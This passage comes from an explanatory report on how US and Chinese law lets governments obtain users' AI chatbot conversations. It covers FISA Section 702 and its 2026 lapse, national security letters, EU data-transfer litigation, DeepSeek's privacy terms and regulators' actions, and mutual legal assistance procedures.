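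Congress responded in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Section 25 of the Act broadened the definition (JURIST, *Controversy and Change*, 2024). The new category covers any service provider with access to equipment that is or could be used to carry or store electronic communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. In January 2026 testimony, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, complained that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. The Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that it would use the new category only for the type of company in the court case, but the statute contains no such limit.

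OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly fall within the definition. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the companies belong to one of the original categories. If it doesn't, which the Tumbler Ridge ruling left possible, they would still have difficulty arguing that they fall outside the 2024 category, because they are service providers with access to servers that receive and store what users type. Federal law defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of writing, images or data over a network, which weakens any argument that a prompt to a machine isn't one. Both companies' transparency reports also mention FISA as a way for the government to request content.

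The wider definition matters more for the businesses a chatbot company relies on than for the chatbot company itself. A landlord with access to the servers, or a contractor who maintains them, could receive a directive that the chatbot company never sees. A bill in the current Congress, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again.

### National security letters and the published ranges

The FBI can more simply find out who is behind an account by issuing a national security letter, a demand for records that doesn't need a judge's approval. The records must be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The type of letter sent to communications companies covers subscriber details and records of use but not content. If an exile uses a chatbot under a false name, the FBI could use a letter to get the email address behind the account.

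The FBI issued roughly 8,900 to 11,200 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, by ODNI's count, and many contained several requests. These totals include letters about Americans and letters to banks and credit agencies, so they are a poor measure of how many letters AI companies received.

AI companies may publish only ranges for the number of national security demands they receive. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 0–249 demands for July to December 2025, affecting 0–249 accounts. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives 0–99 demands for 2024, affecting 0–99 accounts. A 2015 law lets companies choose from several formats, including half-yearly totals in bands of 250, which matches OpenAI's report. Another format allows yearly totals in bands of 100 after a one-year delay, which matches Anthropic's. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures and lost on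 appeal in 2023.

These ranges can't show whether the government has obtained any chats. They start at zero, so a company that received no demands reports the same range as one that received 200. They also combine national security letters, which yield only identifying records, with FISA demands, which can yield content, so even an exact total of 12 might include no conversations. Neither company breaks the figure down by nationality.

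National security demands to OpenAI affected at most 249 accounts in those six months, so none could have covered millions of its users. A demand could still have covered everything that a particular foreign minister typed. If the government served a demand on a cloud host instead of the AI company, the AI company's figures wouldn't include it.

### Why collection outlived the law

The 2024 Act renewed Section 702 only until April 2026. The Trump administration wanted to renew it for another 18 months without changes. Opponents in both parties wanted agencies to get court approval before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, argued that requiring a second approval to look at information the government already had would be a mistake in terrorism and spying cases, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*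 (2026) reports.

Congress twice put off the decision. President Trump signed a ten-day extension on 18 April. CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* attributes that extension to infighting among Republicans. On 30 April, the House voted 261 to 111 for a second extension. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports that it moved the deadline to 12 June.

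On 29 April the House passed a longer, three-year renewal of Section 702, but attached it to a ban on a central-bank digital currency. The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up on 5 June, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Trump had meanwhile chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes a collapse in Democratic support as a result. The law lapsed on 12 June.

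Collection continued because Congress had written a transition rule. Any order or directive already issued stays in force until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, which the Brennan Center calculates will last until 17 March 2027. Until then, providers must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits for doing so. In 2008 the court enforced directives issued under an earlier surveillance law after that law had expired.

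Jay Clayton, now Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. Banner and Backbone adds that he still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared internet companies would begin to refuse to cooperate.

If Congress does nothing before the certification expires, the government will generally have to return to the 1978 procedure of getting an individual order for each target. The professor who only corresponds with ministers would then be much harder to target. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Providers would have reason to resist an executive order, since customers can sue a company that unlawfully discloses their communications.

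Members of both parties wanted to restore Section 702 before the new Congress took office in January, and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. More than 25 civil-society groups opposed the plan because it would avoid a separate vote on a warrant requirement. That requirement would protect only Americans, so an agency could search for a German's messages as it does now.

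### Safeguards for foreigners

In defending Section 702, ODNI stresses that the law does not permit bulk collection and that each selector needs its own written justification. The agencies must report to the court and to Congress every breach they identify, including cases in which an analyst targeted a foreigner without good enough reason. House Intelligence Committee Democrats also defend the programme and describe its targets as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. The government says that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, relies on Section 702.

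Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, also gives foreigners some protection. It requires electronic intelligence gathering to be necessary and proportionate, regardless of a person's nationality. It forbids collection to suppress dissent or to disadvantage people because of their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. For a gay man in a hostile country, that ban probably matters more than any rule about Americans' data. In September 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the agencies had updated their procedures to comply. By then the board had only one member, because Trump had dismissed its three Democrats in January.

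Critics reply that these checks depend heavily on the executive branch supervising itself. *FISA Section 702*, from the Washington privacy group EPIC, objects to the lack of individual court orders. A president can also revoke the executive order without Congress.

A court ruling from March 2026 supports the critics' doubts about supervision. *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the judges objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages from the collected data without the approvals and records the law requires. The judges still renewed the programme for another year. The government's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for publication passed in September, and the ruling remained secret.

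FBI director Kash Patel has told Congress that the bureau's searches are over 99% compliant. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, neither the audits nor the annual count included searches made through the filters. If so, the 99% figure does not cover those searches.

Most of the known abuse concerns Americans, partly because the agencies must record searches that use an American's name or other details. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. ODNI's statistics give no matching figure for searches about foreigners. Even so, the written procedures and target counts give foreigners far more information than China publishes about its own intelligence collection.

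### The European challenge

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker data protection. The European Commission can lift most of these restrictions by declaring a country's protection adequate. It has done this for the United States three times, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down the first two decisions after complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist.

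In the second judgment, *Schrems II* (July 2020), the court found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, noting that American judges approved programmes and not individual targets. It also found that Europeans had no effective way to go to court. The United States had offered an ombudsperson in the State Department, but the court doubted that official's independence and saw no sign that the official could bind the intelligence agencies.

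The United States responded with Executive Order 14086, which limited collection and created a two-stage complaints procedure. A European complains to their national data-protection authority, which forwards the case to an officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A complainant who is dissatisfied with the result can take the case to the Data Protection Review Court, a panel within the executive branch whose judges the Attorney General appoints from outside the government. The court's decisions bind the intelligence agencies. However, the complainant receives only a standard reply that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy, with no confirmation of any surveillance.

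Only people in "qualifying" countries can use this procedure. The United States has approved the EEA countries, Britain and Switzerland. An Egyptian or Indonesian user of the same chatbot has no equivalent procedure.

Based on these changes, the Commission adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. American companies that sign up promise to follow its privacy rules, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can punish most that break the promise. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the new review court was neither independent nor properly established by law, and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval.

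The General Court rejected his case in September 2025. It noted that the Attorney General could dismiss the review court's judges only for cause, and that neither he nor the agencies could interfere with their work. It read *Schrems II* as requiring that a judge be able to review bulk collection afterwards, not that a judge authorise it beforehand. The court judged American law as it stood in July 2023, so Trump's later dismissals of oversight board members did not affect the outcome. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. Such appeals often take more than a year.

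A 2026 US Supreme Court decision then unsettled another part of the framework by giving the president greater authority to remove FTC commissioners, and possibly the heads of other independent regulators. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders*, based on two transatlantic workshops, reports that participants thought the ruling threatened one of the framework's assumptions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, made the same point, noting that the adequacy decision had relied explicitly on the FTC's statutory independence. It asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the framework.

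The ruling directly affects the FTC, which polices companies and has no role in deciding what the NSA may collect. But the ruling's reasoning could still weaken the defence of the review court. If a president can dismiss an official whose job Congress protected by statute, Europeans have good reason to doubt the job protection of the court's judges, which rests on an executive order and a Justice Department regulation.

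Losing the framework would make it harder for European companies, including the providers' own Irish subsidiaries, to send chats to the United States lawfully, but a provider in San Francisco would still be subject to Section 702 directives. The European companies could use standard contracts approved by the Commission, but *Schrems II* requires anyone using those contracts to check whether the destination country's law undermines them, so the companies would have to consider Section 702 again. Keeping the chats in Europe would avoid the transfer problem, but the US government might still be able to obtain them if the American parent controls them.

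## Chinese law and Chinese AI services

When someone in Paris types a question into DeepSeek's app, it goes directly to the company in Hangzhou, which stores it in China. Because DeepSeek's registered office, staff and servers are in China, the Chinese government has nearly all the leverage a government can have over a provider.

People who warn against Chinese chatbots usually cite one broad sentence in the National Intelligence Law of 2017, and lawyers disagree about what it means. The disagreement matters less for chats already on a server in China, because other Chinese laws more plainly allow police and state-security officers to demand data.

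### What the National Intelligence Law requires

The law took effect on 28 June 2017, and the legislature revised it the following April. Carlsson (2025) calls it China's first public regulation of its intelligence work in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National China Centre. The law covers the state-security agencies, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, only the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, directs military intelligence. Agencies under different leadership could therefore contact the same provider.

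The famous Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies seek "necessary support, assistance and cooperation" from organisations and citizens. The Chinese verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "require", and English translations vary.

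Neither article mentions data. Article 16 allows officers on a lawful task who have approval and show their credentials to question organisations and individuals, and to read or take relevant files, materials and items. A chat log could easily count as "materials". Article 15 permits technical surveillance after "strict approval procedures", but it doesn't identify who approves it or mention a judge.

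The law also limits intelligence work. Article 8 requires it to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets or personal information. Under Article 27, anyone may report an abuse, and the authority that receives the report must investigate and tell the complainant the result. But the law gives companies no procedure for asking an independent judge to cancel a demand.

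The penalties look light. Someone who obstructs intelligence work or leaks secrets about it faces discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, with prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. The law sets no fine for companies and no separate penalty for declining to help, so officials would have to treat a refusal as obstruction to punish it. But detention would fall on an individual, and a manager may fear that more than a fine on the company.

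### Is there a duty to hand over data?

On the broad reading, Article 7 creates an enforceable duty to give the intelligence services whatever they ask for. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, takes this view, arguing that because Chinese law mandates cooperation, the government can access DeepSeek's user data without the legal process that a rule-of-law country would require. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, was more cautious about what the duty covers, calling the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended".

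The best-developed narrow reading comes from a dispute about Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Governments were considering whether to ban its equipment from their networks, partly because of Article 7. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and gave it to the American communications regulator in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put four of its claims to other lawyers:

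- No Chinese law empowers the authorities to make Huawei build a backdoor, a hidden route into its equipment.
- Chinese law protects the legitimate interests of businesses.
- The National Intelligence Law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.
- Demands for help with counter-espionage and counter-terrorism must serve clear and specific goals.

Clifford Chance, a London firm, reviewed the opinion and found its analysis sound, but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* criticises Huawei for presenting this review as an independent legal opinion. It adds that one of the opinion's two authors, Chen Jihong, is a Communist Party member, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment or prison. Chen's membership and these risks are good reasons to discount the opinion as independent evidence, but they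 don't show that it misreads the statute.

American professors also disagreed. Donald Clarke, who teaches law at George Washington University, spent more than ten pages of *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019) explaining why the opinion did not convince him. Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reports his view that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement that, by Clarke's account, largely supports Huawei.

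Zhong Lun is most persuasive on backdoors, since the law's general wording about "support" is a weak basis for making a company sabotage its own products. But the authorities don't need a backdoor to read chats that a company already keeps in readable form. Several of the lawyers Yang interviewed thought Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China. One of them, Wang Congwei of the Beijing firm Jingshi, said the company "cannot refuse", citing the national-security and anti-terrorism laws as well as the duty to cooperate with investigations. So even if Zhong Lun is right, DeepSeek users gain little protection.

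The safeguards are harder to assess because no court has tested them. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a demand from Beijing, other than by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese firm, speaking anonymously, said that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun answered that such cases are rare, so the lack of a published precedent is normal. There is also no published case of an agency using Article 7 to punish a company for withholding data.

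Others think the wording of the law matters little. Carlsson writes that the Party's power and long custom made it hard for Chinese people and companies to refuse the security services before 2017, and that the law confirmed this existing practice. Sinopsis agrees, and suggests that foreign governments cite Article 7 because doing so is easier than explaining how the Party controls companies or revealing secret evidence. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that a company that refuses will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister".

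This last view fits the evidence best. Article 7 describes help with intelligence work and contains no standing order to transfer data, so it is weak evidence that Chinese companies automatically send everything to the government. It is equally weak evidence that a company could safely refuse a request. A provider that depends on officials for its licences, and whose founders live in China, has strong reasons to cooperate regardless of which translation of Article 14 is correct.

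### Subsidiaries, employees and exiles

Whether China's National Intelligence Law applies abroad matters for Chinese companies that serve foreigners through an overseas subsidiary. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a report by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, points out that Article 7 has no geographical limit, whereas China's Cybersecurity Law expressly concerns networks in China. It concludes that the law could cover every subsidiary of a group with a Chinese parent, but would cover only the China-based subsidiaries of a group with a foreign parent.

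The report describes three ways that Chinese agencies could reach, for example, a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. They could claim that the law applies to the subsidiary directly. They could approach its Chinese employees, who would still have a duty under Article 7 while abroad. Or they could tell the parent company to instruct the subsidiary and, if necessary, replace its managers. The third approach resembles the American idea of "control" and doesn't depend on a broad reading of the statute.

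The firm read an English translation of the law and applied principles of international law. It said it was giving no view on how a Chinese court would interpret the law, so the report shows only which readings the wording could support. China's official position is narrower. In March 2019 the vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, said that China asks its companies to obey local law when they operate abroad. But Article 10 lets the intelligence agencies work in China and abroad, and a foreign-ministry statement doesn't give a subsidiary any right it could use in court.

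The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), an American government agency, warned that Chinese laws might also compel the Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist China's intelligence services. An American AI provider would expose its users to this risk if it let engineers in Shanghai access its chat database.

China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so if a citizen acquires another passport without giving up the Chinese one, it still regards that person as solely Chinese. Carlsson gives the example of Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who, according to the Chinese authorities, has resumed his Chinese citizenship. She adds that foreign citizenship offers little protection to people with family or property in China.

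China has also claimed power over more of what people say abroad. The Dutch research network China Kennisnetwerk (2026) reports that the Ethnic Unity and Progress Law of 2026 extends to people and organisations outside China, including foreigners, whom the authorities consider to be undermining national unity or fostering ethnic division. If a Uyghur activist in Munich uses DeepSeek, the government that has power over the provider may also want to punish her, and it may have power over her parents.

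### Laws that reach the data more directly

The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, such as a chatbot company in Hangzhou, to give technical support and assistance to police and state-security agencies protecting national security or investigating crime. It also requires them to keep network logs for at least six months, which helps investigators find out who used a service and when. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 kept the duty to assist, stated that cybersecurity work follows the leadership of the Communist Party, added a provision on AI and raised some fines.

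The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. Article 35 requires police and state-security agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" when they need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, and it requires organisations and individuals to cooperate. A company that refuses can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and the managers responsible can also be fined. Because this one statute covers data requests, the duty to cooperate and the penalty for refusal, the argument over Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law is largely unnecessary.

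Espionage cases have their own rules, which the legislature widened in 2023. Article 4, as translated in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), now counts stealing or illegally providing documents, data or materials "related to national security" as espionage, even if they are not state secrets. Article 8 of the National People's Congress' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023) repeats the duty to assist and to keep the work secret. With approval from the head of a city-level state-security bureau, officers may consult and collect data, and the holders must cooperate. Officers may take only what the task requires, but the official who approves the collection belongs to the agency seeking the data.

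The definitions could cover ordinary journalism. Carlsson notes that rules issued in 2017 to implement the earlier Counter-Espionage Law treated "fabricating or distorting facts" in ways that endanger state security as an espionage-related act. Chinese officials have used similar language to describe foreign accounts of human-rights abuses in China. A French reporter who uploads a leaked Chinese document to DeepSeek for translation could therefore give investigators a reason to examine her account, even if she broke no French law.

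China's real-name rules make it easier to link chats to people. The Cybersecurity Law requires services such as messaging and online publishing to check their users' real identities. Separate rules for "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate text, images or sound, require providers to verify users through a mobile number, identity document or similar means. A Chinese mobile number is linked to an identity document because China requires identification to buy a SIM card. Outside China, an email address may reveal less, although payment details and an IP address can still identify the person.

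Under generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must warn the user or restrict the service, keep the records, and report the matter to the relevant authority. This duty applies even if the police haven't requested the conversation or don't know about it. In China, illegal activity can include political speech.

This reporting duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, so it covers a German student using DeepSeek in Shanghai but probably not a German using it in Berlin. The Cybersecurity and Data Security Laws, however, cover networks and data handling in China wherever the user is. A company that screens chats in China for illegal content might use the same system on chats from users abroad, since running one system is cheaper than running two.

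Chinese law also blocks some disclosures. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give foreign courts or police any data stored in China without approval from the Chinese authorities. This is broader than the American ban, under which providers can still volunteer names and payment details to foreign police. If police in Cairo want to know who asked DeepSeek about gay bars, the company needs the Chinese government's permission to give them even a name. That could protect the user, but whether the government refuses depends on what it wants from Egypt.

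### What DeepSeek tells its users

DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 10 February, names Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. as the company responsible for personal data. DeepSeek has no equivalent of OpenAI's Irish company, so Europeans deal with the same Hangzhou firm as everyone else, although DeepSeek has appointed a representative to receive their complaints. According to the policy, "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data in People's Republic of China."

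The company may share this data with law-enforcement agencies and public authorities if it believes in good faith that sharing is necessary for certain purposes. The legal grounds it lists for using European users' personal data include complying with orders from courts or law-enforcement agencies and its own "legitimate interests" in sharing data with regulators and other government bodies. It does not promise to require a warrant before releasing a chat, whereas OpenAI makes that promise for requests from American police.

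DeepSeek keeps account data and prompts for as long as the user has an account, and sometimes longer, for example to deal with a breach of its terms. Users can delete their chat history. The company tells users not to enter sensitive personal data, including anything that reveals religious beliefs, sexuality, health or immigration status. These are the facts most likely to endanger an at-risk user, and people often disclose them to chatbots. The instruction makes users responsible for withholding this information, but if they enter it anyway, it still reaches DeepSeek's servers.

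DeepSeek's terms of service, as CSIS quoted them in early 2025, placed the contract under the law of mainland China. This matters if a user sues DeepSeek, but it adds little to the Chinese government's powers, which come from where the company and its servers are located.

DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover apps that other developers build on its paid platform. A travel app that uses DeepSeek can send a customer's question to China even if the customer has never seen that policy. An organisation that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines does not have to send DeepSeek anything.

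### Italy, South Korea and Berlin

Regulators reacted within days of DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, banned DeepSeek within 72 hours and that investigations followed in 13 European jurisdictions. DeepSeek at first claimed that EU law did not apply to it. Every data-protection authority that considered the claim rejected it, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The Italian ban was still in force a year later.

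DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. It admitted failings, suspended new downloads of its app there and restored them within ten weeks, with an option for users to keep their chats out of training. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, along with device and network data, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek blocked these transfers, and the regulator told it to have the prompts deleted. Christakis links this cooperation to the regulator's record of tough enforcement, including orders to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

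In June 2025 the Berlin data-protection commissioner announced that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring German users' data to China, where the authorities might gain access to it. She reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Both companies declined to remove it.

Christakis thinks the commissioner used the wrong part of the GDPR. The rules on international transfers apply when an organisation subject to the GDPR exports data to another organisation abroad. DeepSeek's users send their chats directly to Hangzhou, with no European company in between, so the transfer rules don't apply under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board. DeepSeek must still have a lawful ground for using the data, tell people what it does with it, and keep it secure. Christakis notes that the powers of the Chinese authorities are still relevant to the security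 requirement.

His objection seems right, which means that, oddly, the EU's special safeguards against foreign government access apply when an Irish subsidiary sends chats to its parent in China, but not when a user sends them there herself. The risk is at least as great in the second case, since no European company holds the data or is responsible for it.

None of these regulators announced that DeepSeek had given a user's chats to the Chinese government. The Italian and German cases also show that a regulator can do little to a provider that has users but no other presence in its territory. DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960% while regulatory pressure was greatest.

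### Qwen, Kimi and Doubao

The same Chinese powers apply to the parents of DeepSeek's main domestic competitors. Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, makes Qwen. Moonshot AI makes Kimi and ByteDance makes Doubao, and both companies are based in Beijing. Users can check which company the terms name, because Chinese groups often serve foreigners through companies elsewhere. ByteDance, for instance, has offered Cici, an app similar to Doubao, to people outside China through a Singapore company.

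A contract with a Singapore subsidiary, like one with OpenAI's Irish company, doesn't remove the home government's power over the parent. In practice, the Chinese government's access depends on whether staff in China can open the data.

ByteDance already uses this arrangement for its video app TikTok, which serves Europeans through an Irish company. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) investigated access to Europeans' data by staff in China and fined TikTok €530 million. TikTok argued that Chinese law did not apply to data that its staff only viewed remotely, but its assessment had identified aspects of Chinese law that ruled out protection equivalent to the EU's. The regulator named the National Intelligence, Counter-Espionage, Cybersecurity and Anti-Terrorism Laws among those that diverged from EU standards.

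TikTok had told the inquiry that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had discovered some there. TikTok said that no data had been shared with the Chinese authorities, according to The Irish Post's *Irish data protection watchdog fines TikTok €530m for transferring users' data*. The regulator found that TikTok had failed to verify that the data was safe, which neither confirms nor refutes that statement. The case does not directly concern Doubao, but it shows that having an Irish company and a European regulator did not keep some of the data out of China.

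### Evidence of actual access

China's legal power to obtain these chats is well established. The Data Security Law and the Counter-Espionage Law provide that power over data on Chinese servers, however one reads the National Intelligence Law. At the end of 2021, the European Data Protection Board published a study of government access to data in China, India and Russia. In *Is it safe to transfer personal data to China, India, or Russia?*, Jarbekk and Aaserud found the study's conclusions unsurprising and thought they would make transfers to those countries difficult.

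Good evidence also shows where some data goes. DeepSeek acknowledges storing chats in China, and the Korean regulator established that prompts reached Volcano Engine. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines that included chat histories. An intelligence service or a criminal could have copied them without asking DeepSeek.

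The evidence is weaker for China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the United States has barred from its market. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had found heavily disguised code in DeepSeek's web login page that connected to China Mobile's infrastructure and could send it some login information. The researchers saw no data go to China Mobile in tests from North America, but they could not rule it out for other users. The finding concerned website logins, so even if the code had sent the data, that would not prove that anyone had read chats.

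American officials have made much stronger claims. In June 2025 an unnamed senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek shared user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. That November the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of giving the Chinese military access to customer data, including IP addresses and payment records. Alibaba denied the accusation. The officials may have had good intelligence, but they published no evidence that outsiders could check, and the United States competes with China in AI.

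No public record shows DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao handing a foreign user's chats to the Chinese authorities. The closest well-documented case involves the American video-call company Zoom. In December 2020 American prosecutors charged a Zoom employee in China with helping Chinese authorities disrupt online meetings commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Zoom said he had also given the authorities user data, including data on fewer than ten people outside China. An older case, Yahoo's part in the jailing of the Chinese journalist Shi Tao, concerned a user inside China.

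The lack of a documented chatbot case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the companies must keep intelligence requests secret. Christakis also found that DeepSeek had not been transparent about possible access by the authorities. A foreign user would probably learn of a disclosure only if it led to a public prosecution or someone leaked it. There is also little reason to assume that an officer reads every chat, since most foreigners' recipes and homework have no intelligence value.

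The risk depends heavily on the user. A Brazilian who asks DeepSeek to correct an essay is unlikely to interest the Chinese government. A Tibetan exile, a diplomat preparing for talks with Beijing or a journalist with sources in China has strong reason to assume that the government can get their chats.

### American and Chinese powers compared

Defenders of American surveillance often contrast it with China's, as Rubio did in his November cable. The contrast is strong for police investigations, because American police normally need a judge's warrant to read a chat. It is weaker for Section 702, under which intelligence agencies choose their own foreign targets.

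The larger difference is in how openly government demands are challenged and overseen. American providers have fought the government in open court and sometimes won. The US government must publish an estimate of how many people it targets under Section 702, and a court has criticised the agencies for breaking the rules. These checks have serious gaps, especially for foreigners, but China has no comparable public record of a provider defeating a demand or a court restraining the security services.

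| | US police | US intelligence under Section 702 | Chinese police and state security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises access | A judge, for content; a subpoena for basic account records usually needs no prior approval | A secret court approves the rules each year; agencies choose the targets | Officials within the police or security agencies |
| Threshold | Probable cause of a crime for content; relevance for basic account records | A non-American, probably abroad, likely to have intelligence on an approved topic | A national-security, counter-espionage or criminal-investigation need, with no published standard of proof |
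| Secrecy | Providers publish counts of requests; the user often isn't told | Directives are secret; providers may publish broad ranges | Providers must keep intelligence and counter-espionage work secret; no public counts comparable to the American ones |
| Provider's power to contest | Can ask a court to quash or narrow the order | Can challenge a directive before the secret court | Can report abuses to the authorities; no known court victory over a demand |
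| Remedies for foreigners | Possible damages, but little chance of excluding the evidence if only the statute was broken | A complaints procedure and review panel for people in the EEA, Britain and Switzerland | Can report abuses to the authorities; no equivalent of the American review panel |

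## Mutual legal assistance between governments

Brazilian police who want a murder suspect's chats from OpenAI usually can't get them with a Brazilian court order, because American law bars the company from giving the contents to foreign police. The Brazilian government can instead ask the US government to obtain the chats under American law. This process is called mutual legal assistance (MLA), and a treaty that commits two countries to it is called an MLAT.

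Countries that have an executive agreement with the United States can avoid this procedure in many cases. *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (Salgado, 2025) describes the options for other countries as MLATs or letters rogatory, an older kind of request between courts. Salgado, who handled government demands at Google for over 13 years, calls these channels slow and "increasingly bogged down".

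### From São Paulo to San Francisco and back

Suppose someone kills a shopkeeper in São Paulo, and a witness says the suspect planned it with ChatGPT. The police first need to make sure the chats aren't deleted. They can ask American investigators to make OpenAI keep a copy. American law allows this for 90 days, with an extension. OpenAI doesn't give anyone the chats at this stage.

The prosecutor then writes a request that sets out the facts, identifies the crime and the account, and gives the reason for thinking the account contains evidence. The request goes to Brazil's "central authority", the office that handles all such requests. That office can return a weak draft. If satisfied, it sends the request to the Office of International Affairs in the US Justice Department.

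The American office checks the request against the treaty and US law. It can ask for more facts, narrow the request or refuse it. American treaties typically allow refusal if the offence is political or purely military, or if helping would harm the country's security or other "essential interests". "Essential interests" is vague enough to cover a prosecution that offends American ideas of free speech, but officials can usually choose whether to refuse on that ground.

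If the office approves, a government lawyer applies to a federal judge. Under *18 USC 3512* (2021), the judge "may" issue the orders needed to carry out a foreign request, including a warrant for stored communications. The lawyer can apply in Washington, D.C., even if the provider is in California.

The judge applies the same probable-cause standard as in an American case, and the warrant must describe what the provider should produce. Police in many countries can get records on a lower standard, so a request that would satisfy a judge there may fail in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges that some foreign partners find the American requirements very demanding, and its guide for foreign prosecutors includes the question "What is 'probable cause' and how do I satisfy this legal standard?"

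Section 3512 also bars a judge from issuing a search warrant for a foreign case unless the conduct, such as murder, would be a crime punishable by more than a year in prison under federal or state law if it had happened in the United States.

The felony rule probably covers warrants for chats, though there is a small doubt because the section lists warrants for stored communications separately from ordinary search warrants. The section's rule on where to apply for a search warrant expressly exempts warrants for stored communications, which would be unnecessary if they weren't search warrants. The felony rule has no such exemption.

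OpenAI then receives an American warrant. The company can ask the judge to quash or narrow the warrant, but it may know little about the Brazilian case beyond what is in the warrant. The suspect normally gets no hearing in the United States.

The warrant also covers chats that OpenAI stores abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice says the Microsoft ruling interrupted its ability to obtain such data for foreign governments, and the CLOUD Act restored it.

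OpenAI gives the chats to the American authorities, who send them to the prosecutor through Brazil's central authority. The United States can attach conditions, such as a ban on using the chats in other cases. If Brazil broke such a condition, the United States couldn't take the chats back, but it could complain or refuse later requests.

Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) describes nearly the same steps for requests to Canada, and argues that the point of the system is "institutional control", not speed. Foreign police never use coercive powers in Canada themselves. A Canadian official reviews the request, and a Canadian judge issues any necessary order. The same kind of review helps at-risk users of American services, because officials and a judge outside the hostile government can each stop the request.

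The protection is weaker for non-content data. The felony rule applies only to search warrants, so it doesn't stop a judge from ordering OpenAI to produce a name, payment details and IP addresses for a foreign case. The Justice Department could still refuse to apply for the order, but OpenAI may voluntarily give those records to foreign police without a mutual legal assistance request.

### Countries without a treaty

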